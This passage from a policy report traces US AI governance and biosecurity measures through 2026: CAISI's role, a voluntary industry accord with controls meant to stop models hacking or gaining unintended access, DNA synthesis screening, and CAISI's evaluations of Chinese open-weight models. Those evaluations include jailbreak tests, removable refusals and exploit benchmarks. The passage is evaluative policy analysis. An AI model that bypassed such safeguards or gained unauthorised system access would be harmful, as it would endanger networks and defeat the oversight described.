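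Two groups of officials can make the same recommendation without one influencing the other. They may be responding to the same facts or hearing from the same companies, and many recommendations were common among specialists before any agency wrote them down. Data centres are an example from outside the reports. Six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure. In June 2025, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* listed the use of federal land for data centres among the activities that Trump had carried over. In July, Trump revoked Biden's order and, in the same document, told officials to offer federal land for data centres, according to the notes to the US Code reprinted by CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. Trump's officials may have been building on Biden's plan, but companies that need a great deal of land and electricity would have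 asked any president for much the same thing.

It helps to ask what the report added to what officials would have known and done anyway, which is similar to the question NTIA asked about open-weight models. Good evidence of influence would be a citation in the later document, an unusual detail that appears only in the two documents, or a person who worked on both. A missing citation is weak evidence against influence, since officials working for Trump had little reason to credit a report that Biden had ordered.

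### The AI Action Plan and the orders around it

The review order gave the same three officials 180 days to write a plan for AI dominance. The administration published it as the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its three parts cover faster innovation, infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and diplomacy and security abroad. The plan recommends dozens of actions to agencies, including some on biosecurity, open-weight models and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

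The plan has no more legal force than the reports had, but it has the backing of a sitting president, who can turn its recommendations into instructions. Trump signed several orders on the day it came out, including one intended to speed up permits for data centres and another that set up a programme to export American AI as complete packages, from chips to applications.

In November 2025, Trump issued an order starting the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to train scientific AI models on government research data. He cited the Action Plan as part of the background. In the 2023 order, Biden had told agencies to check which government datasets could help someone make a weapon. Trump's order treats government data mainly as an asset, although it requires the Energy Department to follow classification rules and vet outside users.

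### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The institute was an office inside NIST, so revoking the order did not close it. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that earlier rules had used national security as a pretext and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

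FedScoop found CAISI's main role "more or less the same", while Investing News Network saw a sharp ideological break. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the first is about the work and the second is about the reasons given for it. CAISI kept the job of testing models, making voluntary agreements with developers and helping to write voluntary standards, and it remained the industry's main point of contact in government.

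Lutnick narrowed some tasks and added others. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine AI systems from rival countries for malign influence and resist what Lutnick considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

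Lutnick kept CWMD's two main subjects, chemical and biological weapons, but the word "demonstrable" could matter a great deal. CWMD's main claim was a forecast that AI could make such weapons easier to develop, and NTIA had wanted officials to list even unlikely risks. An office that deals only with risks someone has already demonstrated would have less reason to prepare for forecast or unlikely ones. Testing a new model before release can itself demonstrate a risk, so the effect depends on how early CAISI gets to see the models.

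The institute did get early access to some models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that had submitted models for security testing by mid-2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this pre-release testing to the Biden administration. The institute is the clearest case of an office that kept working, which matters for all three reports because Treasury, CWMD and NTIA had each expected it to do part of the follow-up.

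### State laws and testing before release

After the 2023 order was revoked, no federal rule required developers of the largest models to report on them, and several states passed their own laws. Trump responded on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models.

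A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump used indirect means, set out in the text that CustomsMobile reprints. The Attorney General had to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and the head of NTIA was to write a condition under which states with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws, except in areas such as child safety and the states' own use of AI.

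Congress was still discussing the idea six months later. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft would set up a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws. The Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. States including New York and California continued to pass laws on the most advanced models.

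On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which let the government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release, if the developer agreed. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the arrangement, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

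Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes this as the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before deployment. That is true of presidential orders, but CAISI was already running such tests under its agreements with companies. The newer element was a set of classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Classified tests can include questions that officials could never publish. The inability to publish such questions was one of the difficulties with CWMD's proposal for standard test questions.

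### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. They agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
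- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports of both.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The signatories said it might make sense "over time" to put the steps into law. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

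Outside auditors are useful if they can see enough and report what they find. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves, so two auditors could examine similar models by different methods and reach opposite conclusions. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran CWMD, had raised much the same objection to the voluntary commitments of 2023. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that he doubted the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to recent hacking incidents involving AI.

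CWMD had recommended outside testing in 2024, including for chemical and biological dangers, but its overlap with the new demands for oversight doesn't prove influence. Crowell & Moring connects those demands with recent breaches by AI agents. It also mentions that California had just passed laws on checking the qualifications of AI auditors, and that some AI executives had been voicing similar concerns for weeks. Any of these is a more likely source than a report from the previous administration.

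On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The order does not apply to historical documents, so the 2024 reports keep their wording.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They had 120 days to consult companies, infrastructure operators, public interest groups and others, and to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, their work was to include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and the way AI companies report breaches. Less than two years after cancelling Biden's order, Trump had returned to one of its main methods, telling officials to study AI's risks and report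 by a fixed date. Biden had divided these subjects among several departments, whereas the new group had to cover them in a single report.

The group adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so the report is due in February 2027. On 3 December its members met the six companies to set dates for the accord, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They said they would aim to have their board committees meet by the same day.

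## What became of the chemical and biological findings

By December 2026, the Trump administration had stricter rules on buying synthetic DNA than the Biden administration had, and CAISI was still testing AI models for chemical and biological dangers. CWMD, the Homeland Security weapons office that had written the CBRN report, no longer existed. The government was still addressing the report's concerns, though few later measures clearly came from the report.

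### Screening and testing under Biden

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released a framework for synthesis screening on 29 April 2024, the same day Homeland Security announced its CBRN report. Biden had ordered both in 2023, so the framework was not a response to the report.

Companies make DNA and RNA (nucleic acids) from sequences that customers send. Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesisers, machines that make shorter pieces on site. Suppliers screen orders by comparing the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The government began recommending screening in 2010, and the industry turned the advice into its own standards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

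The 2024 framework carried out the funding condition in Biden's order and applied it to benchtop machines as well as nucleic acids, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Suppliers had to attest that they screened sequences and customers, reported suspicious orders to the FBI and kept records, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

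Suppliers were therefore vouching for themselves. In July 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told OSTP that this had left dangerous gaps. The group wanted independent assessors to audit suppliers and try to get past their sequence and customer checks.

OSTP had also planned to require suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble anything on the government's list of regulated agents. Until then, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains, suppliers only had to "make efforts" to look for harmful sequences from outside the list. The change matters for AI because design software can alter a sequence a great deal while keeping its function. Gammack, writing as the head of a company that sells synthetic DNA, argued in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that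 most screening compares sequences with known threats and becomes less reliable when a design looks unfamiliar.

Biden's other measure was the National Security Memorandum on AI, signed on 24 October 2024. Such a memorandum instructs the national security agencies, much like an executive order. It made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for testing private models and gave it 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their release. The tests had to cover whether a model could speed up work on chemical or biological weapons. The memorandum also directed the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and required Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks.

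This was the closest Biden came to adopting CWMD's proposal for standard test questions. Classifying the evaluations would have kept attackers from seeing the questions.

The 180 days ended in April 2025, three months after Trump took office. The White House does not appear to have announced whether the memorandum is still in force after his review of Biden's national security memorandums, so its formal status is unclear. It matters less in practice now, because the deadlines have passed and CAISI does the testing under its own agreements with companies.

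### The National Academies study

The National Academies published their study of AI and biosecurity, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025, about two months after the revocation. The study continued because the Academies were working under a contract that the Defense Department had signed by the end of March 2024. The department could still have cancelled the contract, since federal contracts normally let an agency end them for its own convenience. But that would have required a decision, and by January 2025 the committee had been at work for seven months.

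The Academies appointed a committee of outside scientists, who heard from other experts, reviewed published research and agreed on conclusions. Independent reviewers then checked those conclusions. Like CWMD, the committee ran no experiments of its own, but it relied more than CWMD did on published evidence and less on companies' accounts of their own products.

CWMD had spoken to every major developer of language models, but the committee concentrated on AI tools trained on biological data, such as those that predict or design proteins. Its findings therefore mostly concern what the best tools let a skilled scientist do, and provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could help a beginner.

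The committee's answer depended on the difficulty of the task:

- **Single molecules.** AI tools could already design proteins and similar molecules, and a malicious user could in principle apply them to toxins. But a toxin does not spread from person to person, so the harm would probably stay local.
- **Existing viruses.** Tools could predict the effects of some changes to a virus. They could not reliably design changes that would make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, because those traits depend on many interacting factors and researchers had too little data to train on.
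- **New viruses.** No available tool could design an entirely new virus, and the data to train one did not exist.

In every case, someone would still have to make the design in a laboratory and test it, which both the committee and CWMD considered a major obstacle.

Callahan warned in 2024 that AI could invent new pathogens, FedScoop reported. The study suggests that this danger was further off than the 2024 headlines implied, at least for viruses. It does not refute her warning, which was about what AI might come to do.

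Six months after the committee judged that no AI tool could design a new virus, part of its assessment needed updating. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used a version of Evo, the open biological model that Johns Hopkins had mentioned to NTIA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked. The researchers had started from a well-studied natural virus that cannot infect people, so this was a long way from designing a human pathogen.

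The committee had expected change and recommended an "if-then" approach, in which officials would watch for particular developments, especially new datasets linking viral sequences to traits such as transmissibility, and decide in advance how to respond to them. This is more specific than CWMD's report, which left its thresholds to future standards. Datasets are also easier to monitor than models' abilities, because somebody has to collect and store the data before anyone can train a model on it. But the committee also wanted the government to build better biological datasets for research, so officials would have to separate the few dangerous datasets from the many useful ones.

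### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. His main target was "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes to learn how a disease might evolve. He gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework and 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 policy on research with dangerous pathogens.

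Trump's order came shortly after late April 2025, when federal grantees had been due to start complying with the screening framework. Trump was not opposed to screening, and the order told OSTP to add enforcement to the framework, as the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* points out. But the order called for a replacement that did not yet exist, which left laboratories and suppliers unsure which rules to follow.

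OSTP missed both deadlines:

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New screening framework | 3 August 2025 | New policy issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late |
| New policy on high-risk research | 2 September 2025 | New policy dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late |

In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still could not establish whether either replacement existed, according to Legis1 (2026), a site that follows legislation. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that on 2 October, eleven days before the older framework was due to change, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers on how to recognise a dangerous function. The rule itself had only about a month left.

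The AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated the call for better screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders. It warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens, which is close to CWMD's main finding. It recommended requiring institutions with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary attestation. It also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers and for CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including chemical and biological ones.

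These passages overlap with the CBRN report on customer checks and model testing. The overlap is weak evidence of the report's influence, because biosecurity specialists had long supported screening and the Safety Institute was already testing models before Trump took office. The complaint about attestation concerned the 2024 framework, not CWMD's report.

### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

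The new research policy covers dangerous gain-of-function research and certain research with foreign partners, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research on a biological agent falls into this category if it could do significant harm to society and if it aims at, achieves or seriously risks one of several listed outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful or helping it escape treatment. Projects that might meet this definition can still receive funding after an independent body has reviewed them, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

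Earlier policies relied mostly on lists of pathogens. Under the new one, institutions must consider what any proposed experiment could produce, even if the organism is not listed. This helps address AI design tools, which can propose agents that no official has thought to list. The planned change in DNA screening, from judging sequences by resemblance to judging them by function, followed the same reasoning. The drawback is that institutions must now review all their life-science research, including work nobody suspects of being dangerous, and monitor some research that the government does not fund.

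The policy also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). That addresses part of CWMD's concern about weak rules and accidental harm. But Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, didn't mention AI when he described the policy's principles. He wrote that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess risks, and that funders and institutions should be accountable for reporting them. The policy's main motive was the older dispute over gain-of-function research.

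Agencies had up to 120 days to write guidance on carrying out the policy. That period ended on 17 November 2026 if counted from the date on the document. Universities that break the rules can lose funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

### The screening policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House finally replaced the 2024 screening framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons risks, set out the terms in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

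| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same, including subrecipients |
| How a supplier qualifies | It attests that it follows the framework | It obtains certification and uses screening software that NIST has verified |
| Shortest sequence it must screen | 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
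| Benchtop machines | Makers should build in screening | The machine must refuse a job that a verified screener has not authorised, except in limited offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers and screeners both report them |

The largest change is in the second row. Under the 2024 framework, a careless supplier could make the same declaration as a careful one. Now NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, and try to get past the checks used by screeners and suppliers itself. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a reason to check what their staff buy.

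Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed the policy but saw gaps in it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives the views of three of them. Drew Endy of Stanford thought moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder, but doubted that checking individual orders of 50 nucleotides or more was enough when a customer can use several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy old machines back, but this is voluntary.

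The policy also applies only to people who take federal research money. A private company can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Some suppliers will probably screen every order because running two systems is awkward, but the policy does not require it. CWMD most feared people who want to do harm, and they are unlikely to apply for federal grants. The policy still helps if it makes screening normal throughout the industry, which depends on how many suppliers want federally funded customers.

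Another weakness is uncertain funding. NIST already had a programme on the subject, described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, but the agency's new duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy was unsure that the money would arrive in time for the amount of work involved. A later president could also change the policy, just as Trump replaced Biden's framework.

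Only Congress can fix most of this. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741, which would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has similar aims, and both have bipartisan support. NTI's writers want Congress to combine the bills and pass the result early in the term that starts in January 2027.

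Industry also wants a law. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leading DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter. AI companies have some interest in such a law because strong checks on DNA orders make misuse of their models less dangerous and place the cost on someone else. DNA manufacturers have a different reason. Gammack described their existing system as largely an "honor system", in which a company that skips the checks can win orders from those that do them.

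This support helps explain why screening survived the change of president when Biden's reporting rules for AI companies did not. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes screening's political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support for legal requirements, and biosecurity incidents. Screening also slows AI developers down very little, because DNA companies do the checking.

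### The closure of CWMD

CWMD had faced the threat of closure while it was preparing the CBRN report, and it did again under Trump. In April 2025, Callahan, who had left the office that year, defended it in *The Hill*. QOSHE's *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* (2025) reprints the article. She wrote that no single state could prepare for a rare but devastating biological or radiological attack, that closing the office would save little money, and that the House had voted unanimously to renew it in 2023.

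In its budget request for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the administration proposed abolishing CWMD and moving its programmes elsewhere in Homeland Security. Congress did so in the department's spending act, which became law on 30 April 2026. The sums below come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

| New home | What it received | Million dollars |
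|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Training, exercises, local detection and biological programmes, and support functions | 217 |
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk work, planning of detection systems, and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center | 57 |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, technical forensics and development of detectors | 54 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation scanners for cargo and other detection equipment | 42 |
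| Transportation Security Administration, Secret Service and Coast Guard | Portable detectors | 4 |

More than half of the $374 million went to FEMA, which responds to disasters. The risk staff, who were closest to the work on AI, probably went to the Office of the Secretary, since Congress put the CBRN risk function there.

In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026), who writes about chemical security, agreed with moving the cargo scanners to the agency that runs the border and the training to FEMA, which already runs much of the department's training. He objected to the office's loss of rank. An assistant secretary had led CWMD, but a civil-service coordinator with less influence in the department now oversees what remains. The law that established the office still describes an organisation that no longer exists, and Coyle wanted Congress to rewrite it.

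The administration had proposed a different arrangement in its fiscal 2027 request, published 27 days before the spending act became law. CWMD's work on strategy, policy, risk, intelligence, biosurveillance, research and grants would move to a new office in CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. Customs and Border Protection would buy large radiation scanners, and other parts of the department would buy their own portable detectors. The reasoning seems to be that the people who use equipment should choose it, and that the remaining functions fit an agency that already protects infrastructure from attack. The plan would have kept more of CWMD's expertise together than Congress did.

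Neither arrangement suits the work on AI especially well. Work like the CBRN report takes weapons expertise and enough standing to get answers from companies and other departments. A small group inside CISA might have had the expertise, but other departments would probably have been slower to reply to it. CISA did have experience working with private companies, though. Some of CWMD's role had also moved elsewhere, since CAISI was already the main contact for AI developers by 2026.

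In October 2026, Callahan applied her argument to the government as a whole in Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*. She argued that AI safety needs expertise inside government, and that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding that expertise immediately. This follows from her 2024 plan, which relied on the government to supply the weapons expertise that companies lacked.

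Callahan has a personal stake in the reputation of the office she led, but other reports support her account of staff losses. War on the Rocks, a site on defence policy, also lists the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate and the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center among the bodies the administration moved to shrink or abolish. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that as many as 30 White House experts worked on biological security under Biden. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by August 2026 the work was done by a small, changing group that had included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA officers with little background in the field. A former expert told the paper that the White House had damaged its ability to make lasting policy.

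These accounts rely heavily on people who left, and nobody has shown that the staff losses caused the missed deadlines. Despite the losses, OSTP eventually produced a detailed screening policy. But that policy gives much of the difficult work to NIST, so Callahan's point about capacity now applies to NIST too.

### The warning and the newer evidence

CWMD warned in 2024 that AI could lower the barrier to chemical and biological weapons, but did not measure by how much. The best measurement since is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. The researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with language models from mid-2025. Over several weeks, the participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus.

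Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that means nothing on its own. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers' further analysis pointed to a modest benefit, but they could not rule out that there was none. With only nine successes, the trial can show that AI did not turn most beginners into capable virologists, but not that AI gives no help.

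CWMD had expected errors in AI advice and the difficulty of laboratory work to limit the danger, and the trial fits that expectation. In a later analysis, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND read transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle, which makes the trial less reassuring about the future. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes, although they will not give beginners practical skill, and developers have released several generations of models since mid-2025.

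The trial also tested only beginners, whereas CWMD expected the barrier to fall for people at every skill level. The trial therefore gives no evidence about trained biologists, who may get more from a model because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions.

AI developers have taken a more cautious view of their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against CBRN misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help people with basic technical training carry out such misuse. Two months later, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk. Both companies kept these precautions for the models they released in early 2026.

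The classifications and the trial do not contradict each other, because companies add safeguards when they cannot rule out a danger, while the trial tested whether a benefit was large enough to detect. A company's "novice" may also have more training than the trial's participants did. However, the classifications are the companies' own judgments under rules they wrote, and CWMD had complained in 2024 that developers tested their models in different ways.

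SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called this external review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The same digest cites an expert in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* who thought would-be attackers still faced many hurdles, but that the risk would probably be much greater within a year unless someone intervened. CWMD had recommended that outsiders evaluate models under a common framework. SecureBio's review came closer to this than anything available in 2024, but it covered only one company and depended on Anthropic granting access to the full report.

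## What became of the open-weight findings

In July 2024 NTIA advised the government to leave the open-weight models of the time unrestricted and to build a system for monitoring later ones. The Trump administration also declined to restrict open models, and it promoted American ones. Nobody built the monitoring system as NTIA had designed it, though CAISI and others took on several of its parts. By late 2026 testers were finding that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best closed models at hacking, and Congress was debating how to respond.

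### The same policy for different reasons

The Trump White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) cited two benefits of open models that NTIA had also listed, privacy for sensitive data and access for researchers. It called for America to have "leading open models founded on American values" and attributed "geostrategic value" to open models because they could become global standards in business and research. It described the decision to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer" and the government's job as creating a supportive environment.

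NTIA had also made the point about technical standards. But its advice against restrictions depended on the evidence of marginal risk, and it expected officials to review that advice as the evidence improved. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) noted that NTIA admitted to offering "relatively little insight" into future open models. The White House did not make its support conditional on the evidence of marginal risk.

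The new administration kept NTIA's recommendation but not the test NTIA had used to reach it, and the difference has practical consequences. Suppose testers found that a new American open-weight model let beginners break into hospital networks. Under NTIA's test, officials would have grounds to restrict it if the added harm clearly outweighed the benefits. Under the plan, the developer would still decide. If instead the best open models were harmless but Chinese, there would be little to object to under NTIA's test, but under the plan America would be losing a contest over standards.

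There is little sign that NTIA's report influenced the plan. The plan's passage on open models does not cite it, and neither do CAISI's later evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. According to JikGuard's *Trump's AI plan says a lot about open source*, officials did ask NTIA in the plan to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. NTIA's earlier work may explain why they chose it, though they did not ask it to monitor open models.

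### Who does the monitoring

CAISI, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Epoch AI, a private research group, do the most monitoring. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has published a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that the government buys.

| Part of NTIA's scheme | Position in late 2026 |
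|---|---|
| Standard tests of what models can do | CAISI and UK AISI run them; companies with closed models take part voluntarily |
| Compulsory audits of some closed models, where the law allows | No federal requirement; six companies promised in September to hire auditors |
| Rules on which models need testing before their weights become public | None; developers decide |
| A list of risks, each with indicators, thresholds and possible responses | No agency appears to have published one |
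| Measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones | CAISI, UK AISI and Epoch AI do this regularly |
| Restricting a model if the added risk clearly outweighs the benefit | No general power to do so; Congress has discussed one |

The lack of thresholds is probably the most serious gap. CAISI can establish that a model is better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, but no official has decided in advance what score should lead to action, or what the action should be.

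The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. NTIA had wanted models tested before their weights became public, as happened here, but the testers had no agreed standard for objecting to the release and no power over a Chinese company.

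The time CAISI takes to publish its results has varied. It published its results on GLM-5.2, from another Beijing company, Z.ai (Zhipu AI), a month after the model came out. The Center for a New American Security proposed in 2026 that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Such an assessment would help a company decide whether to install the model, but it would not stop the model from spreading.

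### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's interest in these models fits Lutnick's instruction to examine AI systems from rival countries. Its main evaluations since late 2025 are these:

| Model and developer | Published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | Evaluated in November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier |
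| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 17 July 2026 | Overall similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025; in cyber, to Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI (with UK AISI) | 23 July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well below the best US models |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | 17 September 2026 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model so far |

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined them with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

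p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI used the results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then put the abilities on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1, or about a 93% chance of success. CAISI calculated the lag in months by comparing the trend in leading Chinese models' scores with the trend in leading US models' scores.

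According to DeepSeek's own figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as US models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests that developers could not have trained on. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On one set of school competition mathematics problems, they scored 97% and 100%, which shows very little about the difference in their ability because both scores were at or near the maximum.

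CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a published jailbreak. But it never refused to develop attacks on known software flaws when the request had no obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models did. CAISI added that users who run the model themselves can remove its refusals. The results therefore show how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone.

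The testers ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to turn each flaw into as powerful an attack as it can. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available marks and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% a week earlier, but small differences in set-up can move these scores. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, whereas the strongest US models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

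The testers also ran Kimi K3 against a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no defenders and does not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, so the one success is evidence of a threat to small, badly protected firms but not to a well-protected bank.

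### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch's estimate is for general ability, and UK AISI warned against applying its cyber result to other fields.

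Even for a single model, the lag depends on the test:

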